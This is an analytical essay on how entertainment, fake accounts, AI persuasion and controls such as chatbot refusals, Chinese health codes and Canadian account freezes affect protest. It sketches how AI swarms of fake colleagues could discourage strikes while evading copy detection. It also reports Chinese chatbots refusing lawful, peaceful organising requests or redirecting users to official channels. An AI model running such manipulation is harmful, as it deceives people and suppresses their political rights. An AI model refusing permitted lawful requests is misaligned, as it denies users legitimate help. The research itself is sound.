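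People's behaviour supports the same conclusion. East Germans who applied to emigrate risked losing their jobs, so an application was a serious sign of discontent. Between 1985 and 1988, counties in the Dresden district without reception of West German television averaged 6.0 new applications per 1,000 residents, compared with 2.8 in counties with full or partial reception. In the town of Weissenberg, where residents had illegally put up a satellite dish, local officials reported that people had become "much more content" and had withdrawn all their applications to leave. But the officials were pleading with the authorities to let the dish stay, so they had reason to exaggerate.

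The results may reflect the anger of people who missed out on these programmes more than the contentment of those who watched them. Almost everyone else in the country could watch them, and people with poor reception complained to the authorities. When the postal authorities insisted on removing a dish that served 4,000 households in Marienberg, massive protests broke out. In August 1988 the country's leaders legalised almost all private use of satellite dishes. A government that tolerates entertainment to keep people quiet may find it dangerous to take it away.

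### The protests of 1989

Within a year of the survey, mass protests helped bring down the East German government. *Foreign Media and Protest Diffusion in Authoritarian Regimes* (Kern, 2011) matched counties without West German television reception to similar counties that had it, and found no evidence that television affected how fast or how far the protests spread. Protests should have come sooner or more often in counties without reception if television had made people less willing to protest, and in counties with reception if Western news had spread the word about successful protests. In a survey of college students, those who had watched West German television were no more likely to have taken part in the protests.

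The Monkey Cage's *Did Western Broadcasting Help Spur the East German Revolution?* (2011) noted that this finding is relevant to Kuran's and Lohmann's theories, in which news of a surprisingly large protest leads others to join. In this case at least, information from television does not seem to have had much independent effect.

Crabtree, Darmofal and Kern (2015) ran a more detailed test in *A spatial analysis of the impact of West German television on protest*. Their Good Authority article, *How did West German TV affect East German protests?* (2015), describes the data, which cover 2,734 protest events between September 1989 and March 1990. The data come largely from police and secret police records, which are less likely than newspapers to miss small protests. After allowing for more than 20 differences between counties, they found that receiving West German television made protest neither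 more nor less likely.

These results could fit with the survey if news encouraged protest while entertainment discouraged it, and the two effects cancelled out. None of these studies can separate them. Alternatively, the gain in contentment may have been too small to matter. In the earlier example, where the police can punish ten people, a person with G at 4 needs just over 250 others before she joins. If television lowers G to 3.8, she needs about 278. That might stop a protest of 260 people from growing, but it makes no difference to her decision once tens of thousands are marching. Contentment might then delay the first protests without stopping later ones, though Crabtree and colleagues found no effect on the likelihood of a county's first protest either.

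Personal contact seems to have mattered more than broadcasts in spreading protest in East Germany. Stegmann (2018) found that after a 1972 agreement made some East German districts easier for West Germans to visit than others, the more open districts received more visitors and later saw more protest. In *Mass Media and the Diffusion of Collective Action in Authoritarian Regimes*, Crabtree, Kern and Pfaff examined the East German uprising of June 1953, which observers on both sides had attributed to an American radio station in West Berlin. They found no evidence that its broadcasts had spread the revolt, and concluded that social ties had probably played an important part. If so, entertainment may weaken mobilisation more by keeping people from meeting one another than by cheering them up.

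### Growing up with entertainment television in Italy

Evidence on this comes from Italy, where Silvio Berlusconi built up the commercial network Mediaset in the early 1980s. It showed soap operas, cartoons, sport and quiz shows, and carried no news programmes until 1991. By 1985 it reached about half the population with a good signal, and by 1990 almost everybody. In *The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV* (2019), Durante, Pinotti and Tesei studied what happened to places that received Mediaset early. They could compare similar places because hills blocked the signal in some towns but not in others nearby. In the 2017 version of the paper, they estimate that places Mediaset reached before 1985 had about three more years of it during the 1980s than places it reached later.

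Where the 1985 signal was one standard deviation stronger, Berlusconi's party won about 0.85 percentage points more of the vote in 1994, when he first ran for office. Turnout was no lower in any of the six national elections between 1994 and 2013. The estimated effects on turnout are slightly positive, at between 0.2 and 0.5 percentage points, although only the 2013 estimate is statistically significant. In 2013, places with a stronger signal also gave more votes to the Five Star Movement, an anti-establishment party led by a former comedian. Entertainment seems to have changed how people voted without reducing turnout.

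It may have affected other kinds of participation. Among people who were under ten in 1985, a signal one standard deviation stronger lowered the share interested in politics as adults by about 13 percentage points, and the share who belonged to any voluntary association, including parties and unions, by about 10 points. Those with a stronger signal also did worse in numeracy and literacy tests. People who were older in 1985 showed no clear effects of this kind.

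Membership of associations is closer to mobilisation than voting is, because it builds the civic skills in Brady and colleagues' resource model. Entertainment could therefore weaken a society's ability to organise even if turnout doesn't fall. However, this finding comes from the survey answers of one age group, and the researchers tested several age groups and outcomes, which makes a chance result more likely.

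Lack of time is probably not the whole explanation. In a 1983 national survey, Italians watched an average of 2.9 hours of television a day, or about 20 hours a week. A weekly two-hour union meeting would have taken only a tenth of that time, so adults could have attended if they had wanted to. The clearest effects also appeared among people who were children at the time, years before they could join a union. Perhaps those children missed out on group activities and never got into the habit. Such an effect would take many years to appear, so it would be of little use to a ruler facing a strike next month.

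### When people can read the news but don't

Entertainment can crowd out political information only if people would otherwise have looked for that information. Chen and Yang (2019), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, tested this on students in Beijing by giving some of them free software to bypass China's internet censorship. The 18-month experiment began in late 2015 and excluded students who already used such software.

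According to Chen and Yang's 2018 draft, only 55 per cent of the students who received the offer alone activated the software. Some students also received a free account with Youku, a video-streaming service, and 86 per cent of them activated it within a week. The way the researchers distributed the software therefore probably does not explain the low interest in uncensored internet access. Students who used the software regularly without further encouragement spent an average of 79 minutes a day on foreign websites, mainly Google, YouTube, Facebook and Twitter, but almost no time on foreign news sites. Some may have found political material on YouTube or Twitter, but the researchers could not see what they watched or read there because of encryption.

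Other students received four months of encouragement, first through newsletters about foreign websites and then through news quizzes with small cash rewards. The newsletters had little effect. Once the quizzes began, students with the software read the Chinese edition of the New York Times for an average of 5.6 minutes a week, and they kept reading after the rewards stopped. By the end of the experiment, about 23 per cent of these new readers were paying for their own uncensored access. Because small rewards had changed the students' behaviour, Chen and Yang concluded that fear was probably not the main obstacle. The students had apparently underestimated how useful they would find the news.

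Stanford SCCEI's summary of the study, *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, reports that the new readers' trust in the Chinese government was 21 per cent lower. They were also 42 per cent more likely to know about protests in Hong Kong and 64 per cent more likely to plan on graduate study abroad. But Chen and Yang found no change in direct opposition such as protesting. The students responded by preparing to leave, much as discontented East Germans had applied for exit visas.

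These were students at two universities, most of them at an elite one, so they may have had more to lose from protest and better chances of leaving than other people. They also learned about the news alone. If one student had read about a censored event, her roommate was 12.7 percentage points more likely to answer a question about it correctly. That is a modest effect for people who share a room, so each reader is left unsure how many others know. Paul Lazarsfeld, who had studied Marienthal, described another obstacle in a 1948 essay with Robert Merton, which argued that people who follow the news closely may come to mistake knowing about a problem for doing something about it.

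Chen and Yang also estimated, using a simple model, that giving many more students free access would not spread information widely, because few would look for it and they would tell few others. If all students received the same encouragement as well, enough of them would read and talk about the news to inform the whole student population. Low interest in news is therefore a fragile form of control, since a big event that makes people curious might have the same effect as the quizzes.

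### What ranking changed on X

Feeds differ from television in that software chooses the content for each user, and experiments can switch that choice on or off. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, did this on X, formerly Twitter, in the summer of 2023, without the company's involvement. They paid American users to keep either the ranked feed or a chronological feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the study. Some participants also installed a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts each feed would have shown them:

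| Share of posts | Chronological feed | Ranked feed |
|---|---|---|
| From entertainment accounts | 42% | 52% |
| From political activists | 22% | 27% |
| From news outlets | 27% | 11% |
| With political content, from any account | 47% | 50% |

Ranking thus gave users more entertainment and slightly more politics, but much less professional news. As the invented example suggests, ranking for engagement favours posts that people react to. Posts in the ranked feed had on average almost five times as many likes as those in the chronological feed.

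Among people who had previously used the chronological feed, 82 per cent of those who switched to the ranked one used X at least as much as before, compared with 77 per cent of those who did not switch. The two groups were equally satisfied with their lives, so the study offers no sign that the ranked feed made people content. But the opinions of those who switched became more conservative. For example, 25 per cent considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20 per cent of those who stayed on the chronological feed. They were also more likely to follow conservative activists. Their party loyalties and their hostility towards the other party did not change.

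Switching the ranked feed off did not have the opposite effect. People who moved to the chronological feed kept roughly the same opinions and kept following much the same accounts. This may explain why participants in an earlier experiment used Facebook and Instagram less, but did not change their political views, when their ranked feeds were replaced with chronological ones during the 2020 American election. Giving users the option of an unranked feed may therefore do little for those who have spent years on a ranked one. However, only about a quarter of the participants had been using the chronological feed before the study, and they may have differed from the rest in ways the researchers could not measure.

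The experiment counts against the idea that capturing people's attention keeps them out of politics. The ranked feed held people's attention better and showed them more entertainment, but it also showed them more posts from activists and changed their views. Someone who follows activists is presumably more likely to see calls to protest. However, the study's main measures did not include protest, voting or volunteering, and people whose opinions changed may not have acted on them. The results also depend on one company's choices at one time, and the changes in opinion seem to have occurred mainly among Republicans and independents.

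### Generated entertainment and companion chatbots

A ranked feed can only choose from what people have already posted. A system that generates content can make something new for one viewer, see when she stops watching, and adjust the next version. In the invented example, the comedy clip scored 2.0 because it was the best clip available. A generated clip could suit her sense of humour and mention her town, and might score 3 or 4, pushing the notice of the tenants' meeting further down. Nobody else would have seen it, so she couldn't talk about it the next day with other viewers, as East Germans could after watching the same programme.

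A companion chatbot is a program that plays a lasting character, such as a friend or partner, and can be available at any hour. Like a video feed, it takes up time, but it may also provide company. Someone who feels less lonely because of a chatbot might have less reason to seek company at a union meeting or a rally. The chatbot might also give them the confidence to go, or tell them about the event. Evidence about television cannot show which effect is stronger, because viewers cannot converse with a television.

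There is better evidence on chatbots as a source of political information. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 2,499 British adults just after the general election of July 2024. About a third of chatbot users, or 13 per cent of eligible voters, had used a chatbot for political information relevant to their vote. In experiments with 2,858 people in total, participants researched topics such as immigration and climate change. Those who used a chatbot came to believe more true statements and fewer false ones, to the same extent as those who searched the web, and took slightly less time. This held even when the researchers instructed the chatbot to flatter users' existing views or to argue for one side.

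So a chatbot need not leave people less informed. But the participants in these experiments had agreed to research politics, and people may look for little political information when nobody asks them to, as Chen and Yang's students did. A person who talks to a chatbot only about her day or her favourite series won't learn about immigration policy just because the chatbot can explain it. The experiments also used older models, and most participants did not use them for companionship.

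The survey did ask whether chatbots had affected people's intention to vote. Of those who had used one for political information, 60 per cent reported no influence. Among the rest, 79 per cent felt encouraged to vote and 21 per cent discouraged. These are people's own impressions, and those who consult a chatbot about an election are probably more interested in politics than those who use one as a companion. Luettgau and colleagues describe field data linking chatbot use to later attitudes and behaviour as "extremely sparse". Researchers could test the effect more directly by giving a random group of people free access to a companion chatbot for several months and comparing their attendance at meetings and protests, and their official voting records, with those of a group not given access.

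## Fake citizens and messages that discourage taking part

In the example of the tenants' meeting, nobody intended the notice to end up at the bottom of the feed. Someone who wants to keep people away can bury such a notice deliberately by flooding the feed with other posts. They can also send false signals to make people think that others will stay at home, or that taking part is pointless or dangerous. The sender often poses as an ordinary citizen, because a government spokesman's claims are weak evidence of what the neighbours will do.

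### How the two methods work

Suppose there are 500 posts under a hashtag about high rents, and ten of them give the time and place of a rally. Someone who reads 50 posts at random has about a 65 per cent chance of seeing at least one of the ten. If an official adds 4,500 posts about a food festival, that chance falls to about 10 per cent. The chance that she and a friend who does the same both see one falls from 42 per cent to just under 1 per cent. Flooding therefore damages common knowledge even more than individual knowledge. It also deletes nothing, so nobody can complain that a post was removed.

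This arithmetic applies to lists that show posts in chronological order, such as some hashtag pages and comment threads. On a ranked feed, 4,500 dull posts may rank too low for many people to see, unless fake accounts also like and reply to them.

False signals can discourage people who already know about the action from joining it. Suppose a firm has 1,000 workers, and 60 of them have said in a group chat whether they will strike. Half say yes, so a worker who treats the chat as a fair sample expects 500 strikers. Then 40 fake colleagues join and say no, so only 30 out of 100 now say yes and she expects 300. If she will strike only when she expects at least 400 strikers, she goes to work. Telling her that some accounts are fake may not solve the problem, because if she can't tell which ones, she may also stop believing the real colleagues who promised to strike.

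### Fabricated posts in a Chinese district

The most detailed record of flooding comes from Zhanggong, a district of about 470,000 people in Jiangxi province in southern China. In December 2014 an anonymous blogger published emails from its Internet Propaganda Office. King, Pan and Roberts extracted 43,757 posts from these emails for *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction* (2017). People, not bots, had written the posts on official instructions while posing as ordinary citizens. Nearly all the posts came from more than 200 government offices, including the tax and sports bureaus. Chinese internet users call such writers the "50-cent party", after a rumoured fee per post, but the emails contained no sign of one.

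In a random sample of 200 leaked posts by these writers, King and colleagues found none that argued with anyone or taunted foreign countries. Most journalists and scholars had believed that the writers argued with the government's critics. King and colleagues estimated that about 80 per cent of all the posts were cheerleading, such as patriotic slogans or thanks to revolutionary martyrs. They concluded that the government wanted to change the subject, especially when people might gather in the streets.

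The main evidence is the timing of the posts. Within hours of an email about riots in Shanshan, in Xinjiang, the office reported that it had produced hundreds of posts on subjects such as local economic development. A burst of 3,500 posts followed an explosion at a railway station in Urumqi, also in Xinjiang. But Xinjiang is in China's far north-west, so people in Zhanggong could hardly have joined any unrest there, and at most the office was diverting them from talking about it.

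The other six large bursts coincided with holidays, political meetings and government campaigns. The largest, with more than 18,000 posts, came at the Qingming festival, when Chinese people honour their dead. King and colleagues point out that officials fear protests on such dates. But a propaganda office would probably praise fallen soldiers at Qingming even if it expected no trouble, so these bursts are weaker evidence of an attempt to prevent protest.

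### Where the figure of 448 million comes from

King and colleagues estimated that the Chinese government fabricates about 448 million posts a year. They extrapolated this from Zhanggong in four steps:

1. The archive contained 30,215 posts from a single year. The researchers also found 1,031 local accounts on Weibo, a microblogging site, that seemed to exist only for this work, and the archive mentioned 202 of them. Assuming that the archive had missed posts in the same proportion, they multiplied 30,215 by 1,031/202 and got about 154,000.
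2. Zhanggong had about 290,000 internet users, which gives 0.531 fabricated posts per user.
3. Applying this rate to the whole of Jiangxi gave 10.65 million posts.
4. They divided this by the number of internet users in Jiangxi and multiplied the result by China's 618 million users, which gave 448 million.

The third and fourth steps use different numbers of internet users for the same province, about 20.05 million and 14.68 million. The smaller number raises the rate from 0.531 to 0.726 posts per user without any new evidence. Keeping the rate at 0.531 throughout gives a total of about 328 million posts.

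The first step is also uncertain. Accounts that existed only for this work wrote 689 of the 43,757 leaked posts, yet the researchers used the number of such accounts to scale up the total fivefold. They put an account in this group if it had commented on or forwarded the district government's posts and had ten followers or fewer. Some real residents must fit that description. If half of the 829 accounts outside the archive belonged to real residents, the national figure would fall to about 196 million, again assuming a constant posting rate per user.

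As a check, the researchers sent friendly private messages to suspected accounts across China, asking whether the owners had experience of "public opinion guidance". Of those who replied, 59 per cent said yes, compared with 57 per cent of writers known from the leak and 19 per cent of other users. This suggests that most of the suspected accounts had been correctly identified, although only 6.5 per cent of the people contacted replied. The researchers gave no margin of error, and one district may not represent the whole country. A total in the hundreds of millions is plausible, but the exact number is unreliable.

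Even 448 million posts would be a small part of what Chinese users wrote. About 212 million of them would have gone to commercial sites, which carried about 80 billion posts a year, so roughly one post in 380 there would have been fabricated. (King and colleagues say one in 178, apparently because they also counted the posts on government sites.) So few posts could hide other content only if they came in bursts aimed at particular pages, and the researchers could not measure whether the bursts distracted anyone.

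### What language models change

If officials spent two minutes on each post, writing 448 million posts would take them about 15 million hours, or a year's work for more than 8,000 people. Generating the same number with a language model would cost about $45,000, assuming a price of one dollar per 10,000 short posts.

Models can also do things that a rota of tax officials cannot. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*, defines a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that keep lasting identities and memories, and pursue shared goals while varying what they write. The agents also adapt to people's reactions, need little human oversight and can work across several platforms.

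In a workers' group chat, a fake colleague who has complained about the canteen for six months would be more convincing than one who joined yesterday. The fake colleague could tell a young father that he can't afford to lose the pay, and an older worker that the last strike achieved nothing. Because the fake accounts' messages would be worded differently, software that looks for copied text would not catch them. The operator could also test thousands of messages and keep those that most often draw discouraged replies.

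Schroeder and colleagues suggest that swarms could create a false impression of consensus and operate at the edges of social networks, where mobilisation often begins. They mention voter suppression as one possible use. They present these harms as projections, and note that people may respond to fake accounts by moving to smaller groups or to news sources they trust. That could protect an existing circle of activists but would make it harder for them to reach strangers.

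AI makes posts easy to produce, but they still need an audience. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Rybar, a pro-Russian media network, who generated seven posts for X with a single prompt. Six different accounts published one each. The most viewed post, from an account with over 600,000 followers, had more than 150,000 views, while the least viewed, from an account with 827 followers, had 57. The model and prompt were the same, so the difference in views was probably due mostly to the number of followers.

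### Operations that AI companies have found

The same report describes an operation that used both flooding and false signals. The evidence comes from a ChatGPT account linked to a person associated with Chinese law enforcement, who asked ChatGPT to polish progress reports on "cyber special operations". The progress reports claimed that 300 people in one province worked on these operations, using AI models that ran on their own computers. They also claimed that the operators filled conversations critical of the Communist Party with irrelevant material, and created dozens of copies of the dissident Hui Bo's X account so that people looking for him would find the copies. When OpenAI searched X for his name, several copies appeared among the top results.

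Other tactics made speaking out seem dangerous. According to the user, operators posed as American immigration officials and warned a dissident, apparently living in the United States, that their public statements had broken the law. OpenAI could not confirm this. The user also claimed that the harassment had made some dissidents less active or led them to give up. But an official reporting to superiors has reason to exaggerate, and by the reports' own figures, fewer than 150 of more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms had received over 300 shares or comments.

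Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a commercial platform, linked to a company in Istanbul, that used the Claude model to target voters in Malaysia. The platform combined census data with millions of voter records to profile all 222 parliamentary constituencies, and ran about 1,000 fake X accounts. Each account behaved like a normal user for a while before joining the campaign, and the software regularly changed its internet address. These precautions show that the effort now goes into avoiding detection, since writing the posts is easy. Anthropic found no evidence that the campaign had spread into genuine communities.

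Producing fake news to discredit protesters does not require a government or a large staff. In Bangladesh, one person used a program called "fake_news_3.py" to produce at least 1,500 invented headlines and 300 false stories for rural viewers, some of which smeared student protest leaders as foreign agents. The stories favoured the Awami League, which protesters had driven from power in 2024, but Anthropic found no proof that the party was involved. Such smears could make people less willing to follow the students, but it is unknown how many people believed them.

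Both companies can see only how people use their models, and both have an interest in showing that they catch abuse. Their reports are good evidence that people attempt such operations, but they cannot show how common successful ones are.

### Reach and effect

Even a large audience does not prove that an operation changed anything. In *How deceptive online networks reached millions in the US 2020 elections*, Appel, Kim and colleagues (2026) used internal Meta data to count the people who saw posts from 49 networks of accounts that hid who ran them. The posts reached at least 37 million American adults on Facebook, about 15 per cent of active users. Three networks accounted for over 70 per cent of the people reached, largely because genuine users reshared their posts. Two of those three apparently used politics only to make money.

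But the average person reached on Facebook saw fewer than five pieces of this content in almost eight months. In the weeks before the election, it made up about 0.3 per cent of the political content they saw there. Appel and colleagues measured exposure, so their figures don't show whether anyone stayed at home as a result. An earlier case gives some reason to doubt it. Schroeder and colleagues cite research on the Twitter accounts that Russia's Internet Research Agency ran during the 2016 American election. One per cent of users saw 70 per cent of the material, and the researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout.

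Both cases predate cheap AI-written text. A swarm might reach people more often and hold conversations with them, so these results are not enough to determine what it could achieve. But they show that a campaign can be reported as reaching tens of millions of people even if each person saw only a few posts.

### The New Hampshire robocall

The best-known AI-generated message telling people not to take part is a recorded phone call that thousands of New Hampshire residents received on 21 January 2024, two days before the state's presidential primary. A voice that sounded like President Joe Biden's told them to save their vote for the November election, falsely implying that they couldn't vote in both. Steve Kramer, a political consultant who had worked for Biden's rival Dean Phillips, admitted commissioning the call. A magician said he had made the recording in less than 20 minutes for $150.

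Nobody seems to have measured how many people stayed at home because of the call imitating Biden's voice. New Hampshire's attorney general estimated that 5,000 to 25,000 calls were made. Biden beat Phillips by about 55,000 votes in the Democratic primary, so the calls cannot have changed the winner. An effect on turnout is harder to rule out. If one in fifty of 25,000 recipients had stayed at home, that would have been 500 people in a primary with about 124,000 voters, which is too few to notice. Experiments with recorded calls that encourage people to vote have generally found little or no effect, though a familiar voice giving false information might have more effect.

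The call attracted national attention within a day, which probably limited the damage. The federal communications regulator later fined Kramer $6 million, but in 2025 a jury acquitted him of voter suppression and of impersonating a candidate. He said he had wanted to warn people about AI. Messages sent to a few hundred likely strikers, each in the voice of someone the recipient knows, would be much less likely to reach a journalist.

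### From persuading people to act to persuading them not to

Experiments with live conversations give more reason to take AI persuasion seriously. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, first released in June 2026) describes experiments in which paid participants chatted by text about British policy issues with either an AI system or a human, without being told which. The humans included champion debaters, who could prepare for weeks and win up to £1,000. On a 100-point scale, the AI moved people's opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did, and 5.9 points further than professional fundraisers did.

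The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much information it provided. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as a debater, it made only about 12 and did no better than the debaters, who had by then received coaching. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, which would help anyone sending false signals.

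In the last experiment, participants received £1 and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a chat about a neutral topic, professional fundraisers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, the effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect on donations was no longer detectable. A short-lived effect might still be enough to weaken a protest, because people need to stay at home only on the day.

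Signing a petition is closer to collective mobilisation than giving to charity is. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked AI models to persuade British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament. Conversations of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 points in another.

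The versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Giving people facts about the issue was effective at changing their opinions, but it was the least effective of eight strategies for getting them to sign. The extra signatures came mainly from people who already sympathised with the petition. So an AI might keep someone at home from a march without changing her mind about the cause, and she might still go even if it convinced her that the march was pointless.

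All these experiments tested attempts to get people to act, so they do not show that people can be persuaded not to act. The participants could sign or donate within minutes of the conversation. If a message discourages someone from joining a march, its effect has to last until the day, while friends keep asking whether they are coming. But staying at home takes no effort, and a tired person may need only a small excuse. The sympathetic people who responded to the petition appeals are also the ones an opponent of the march would most want to discourage.

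Testing this directly would be difficult. If 5 per cent of a group would normally join a protest, no message can lower that share by more than 5 points. To detect a fall from 5 to 4 per cent reliably, researchers would need about 6,700 people in each of two groups. They would also have to try to talk people out of exercising a political right, which an ethics committee might not allow. A safer study could recruit people who already intend to sign a petition, have an AI argue against signing, and count how many still sign.

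## Control over what AI systems and networks will do, and for whom

Deployment controls are the rules and technical limits, set by whoever runs an AI system or network, on what it does and for whom. A chatbot's refusal to draft a strike leaflet is one example, and a government order to switch off a city's mobile internet is another. Someone who receives a discouraging message can ignore it and go to the march, but they have less choice if a chatbot refuses to help them plan it, or if their travel pass, bank card or phone stops working that morning.

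These controls can act at six points:

| Point of control | What happens | Who is likely to notice |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The model learns to decline certain requests | The user who asks |
| Filtering | Separate software blocks a request before it reaches the model, or an answer before it reaches the user | The user who asks |
| Accounts | The company suspends a user | The user and perhaps their contacts |
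| Place or status | The service works only in some countries, or only for people whom a database clears | Everyone it excludes |
| Records | The company tells the authorities what users asked, paid or did | Often nobody |
| Network | The operator blocks an app or cuts the connection | Everyone in the area |

A filter on a company's servers affects only that company's service, whereas a refusal that comes from training, as Liu and colleagues point out, remains in every copy of the model that other people download and run. Both are hard for outsiders to measure. Researchers can count posts that disappear from a website, but to learn what a chatbot refuses, they have to test it with their own prompts.

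### What Chinese censors removed

Chinese social media companies had to delete political posts long before chatbots existed. For *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression*, King, Pan and Roberts (2013) downloaded millions of posts from nearly 1,400 Chinese services before censors could reach them, and later checked which had been deleted. They looked for sudden bursts of posts on one subject and compared the share censors removed during each burst with the share removed at other times.

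According to a summary by Lantern, which makes software for getting round censorship, the share of posts censored rose by an average of 27 percentage points when the subject had potential for collective action. It fell slightly when the subject was government policy or other news. Posts that supported the state disappeared about as often as posts that criticised it. Harvard Magazine's *Harvard team probes Chinese censorship of social media* reports that posts about the artist Ai Weiwei jumped after his arrest in April 2011, and that censorship rose sharply, which King attributed to the risk of protests.

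In a follow-up experiment published in 2014, the three researchers submitted their own posts to 100 Chinese sites and checked which posts appeared. They also set up their own social media site in China to see what censorship software a company receives and to ask the supplier how to use it. Again, posts about collective action were more likely to be censored, and whether they criticised the government made little difference.

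A ruler has reason to tolerate criticism, because it reveals which officials are corrupt and which policies people hate. But the finding may overstate how much criticism the censors tolerated. Dimitar Gueorguiev and Edmund Malesky later argued that some of the criticism in the 2013 study's data was criticism the government had invited through public consultations. The data are also from 2011, before Xi Jinping came to power.

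### What Chinese chatbots refuse

Chatbot companies in China have similar duties under rules from 2023, which require them to restrict content that threatens state power, national unity or social stability. A technical document of February 2024 set out a test for this. A company had to keep at least 500 questions that its model should refuse, and the model had to refuse at least 95 per cent of a sample of them. The company also had to keep at least 500 questions that the model should answer, on subjects such as China's political system and history, and the model could refuse no more than 5 per cent of those. A national standard with broadly similar requirements succeeded the document in November 2025.

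Liu and colleagues tested what triggers a refusal. They wrote 216 political requests on 18 topics, all for lawful and peaceful activity. Some asked for help organising other people, such as running a petition campaign, and others asked only for help stating an opinion. Half of the requests supported the government and half opposed it. The researchers set each request in China, in a foreign democracy and in an invented place, changing only the names of the cities and the government.

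These are the shares of English-language requests that the models explicitly refused:

| Models | Organising | Opinion only | Set in China | Set in a foreign democracy | Set in an invented place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four from Chinese developers | 59.7% | 32.6% | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four from American developers | 15.0% | 0.5% | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Two small open-weight models | 48.6% | 5.6% | 36.8% | 22.2% | 22.2% |

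(Open-weight models are ones that anybody can download. One of these two is American and the other Chinese.)

The Chinese models refused 23.6 per cent of requests to state a pro-government opinion, but 53.7 per cent of requests to organise people in support of the government. For non-political activities, asking for help with organising raised refusals by only 8 percentage points. Kimi, one of the Chinese models, gave a detailed plan for a petition in a Canadian city, but declined to help with the same petition in Chinese cities and pointed the user to official channels.

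These models also refused more than the censors' behaviour in 2011 would suggest, turning down 42 per cent of requests that criticised the government without organising anyone. When asked to sort the requests instead of carrying them out, they could tell criticism from organising, and the three models that completed this task labelled such criticism correctly 95 per cent of the time. A likely reason for the refusals is that a company has more to fear from one answer that goes too far than from many unhelpful ones. If so, the government loses some of the information that tolerated criticism used to give it.

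When the researchers repeated the test in Chinese, the gap between organising and opinion was much the same, at 29 points. The gap between China and a foreign democracy shrank from about 62 points to about 20, partly because the models more often avoided the question without refusing it. They recommended official channels or gave heavily qualified help in 23 per cent of their answers, compared with 2 per cent in English. The testing rules limit how often models can refuse, which may encourage this. A person who asks for help with a petition and gets a page about the official complaints office may not realise that the answer was restricted.

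The evidence on overall levels of refusal is less consistent. Liu and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Jennifer Pan and Xu, which found that Chinese models refuse politically sensitive requests much more often than foreign models do, especially on subjects that are sensitive in China. But when Liu and colleagues compared political requests with equally harmful non-political ones, the Chinese models' extra reluctance on politics could have been due to chance, and it disappeared when they excluded two of the American models.

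None of this research measured whether refusals stop anyone from protesting. A chatbot's refusal mainly raises T, the time and effort that organising takes. The increase is probably small, since people wrote petitions by hand for centuries. Refusals would matter more if people came to depend on AI systems for most of their writing, translation and planning. The political scientist Margaret Roberts has argued that censorship often works through this kind of friction, because a small extra effort puts off most people.

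### Red health codes in Henan

Controls on movement are harder to work around. In spring 2022, several small banks in Henan, a province in central China, stopped paying out deposits, and customers planned to travel to the provincial capital, Zhengzhou, to demand their money. China was still using its Covid app, which gave each person a coloured code. A green code let people into stations, shops and offices. According to Sixth Tone, an online magazine based in Shanghai, a red code was supposed to be only for people with the virus and their close contacts.

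In June, depositors told Fortune that their codes were green when they left home but turned red when they scanned in at Zhengzhou's main railway station (Luo, 2022). SHINE's *Red card for officials over Henan red code drama* reports that others still had a green code on arrival but lost it once somebody identified them as depositors with a grievance. With a red code they could not move freely around the city, so they could not protest outside the banking regulator's office.

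The city's Communist Party discipline body found that 1,317 depositors had received red codes. Of these, 446 had scanned a site code in Zhengzhou. The other 871 were outside the city and had scanned Zhengzhou site codes that other people sent them, perhaps to find out whether it was safe to travel. The officials could do this without AI because they had a list of the banks' customers and the power to change entries in a health database.

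On 22 June the discipline body announced that it had punished five officials. It blamed the decision on Feng Xianbin, deputy secretary of the city party's politics and law committee, and Zhang Linlin, who headed the city's Communist Youth League. Both held senior posts in Zhengzhou's Covid command. The other three had carried out their instructions. The findings are unusually good evidence of suppression because the party itself said that officials had deliberately assigned the codes without justification.

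The punishments did not end people's suspicions, and may not have ended the practice. Sixth Tone's *Henan Bank Depositors Continue to Worry About Red Health Code* (2022) reports that more people received red codes in early July. Many said the code turned green as soon as they rang the city's hotline, which suggests it did not reflect a medical risk. On 10 July a large crowd of depositors still protested outside the central bank's Zhengzhou branch, and men in plain clothes beat some of them. The next day the authorities announced the first repayments. The red codes may have delayed the protest by a few weeks, but they also gave the depositors a second grievance and brought them national attention.

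### Frozen bank accounts in Canada

Canada's government used banks in a similar way in February 2022. Protesters against Covid restrictions had blocked central Ottawa with trucks for more than two weeks, and others had blocked US border crossings. On 14 February the government invoked the Emergencies Act, which no government had used since parliament passed it in 1988. CityNews' *Feds appealing use of Emergencies Act during ‘Freedom Convoy’ at Supreme Court* (2026) lists the resulting powers, which included banning some public assemblies, banning support for participants and instructing banks to freeze assets.

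Under this instruction, banks had to look for property they had "reason to believe" belonged to someone involved in the banned protests. They then had to freeze it and inform the police or the intelligence service, without a court order. They froze between 200 and 300 accounts. The government withdrew the emergency measures on 23 February.

Freezing a protester's account raises both F, the harm that punishment does, and T, because a protester without money for food and fuel can't stay long. The freeze also takes effect before anyone has proved an offence. But the police cleared the streets of Ottawa within a week of the order, so nobody can separate the effect of the freezes from the effect of the police action.

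The courts have so far ruled against the government. In January 2024 a federal judge found that freezing the accounts was a seizure and that the order breached the constitutional protection against unreasonable search and seizure, as JURIST (2024) reported. In *2026 FCA 6* (2026), the Federal Court of Appeal confirmed that the government had exceeded its legal authority and violated this protection and freedom of expression. The court accepted that the economic order had a pressing aim but called its implementation "ad hoc and fraught with confusion". According to a summary on Mondaq, a legal commentary site, the court said the order had "effectively deputized" the banks as agents of the police.

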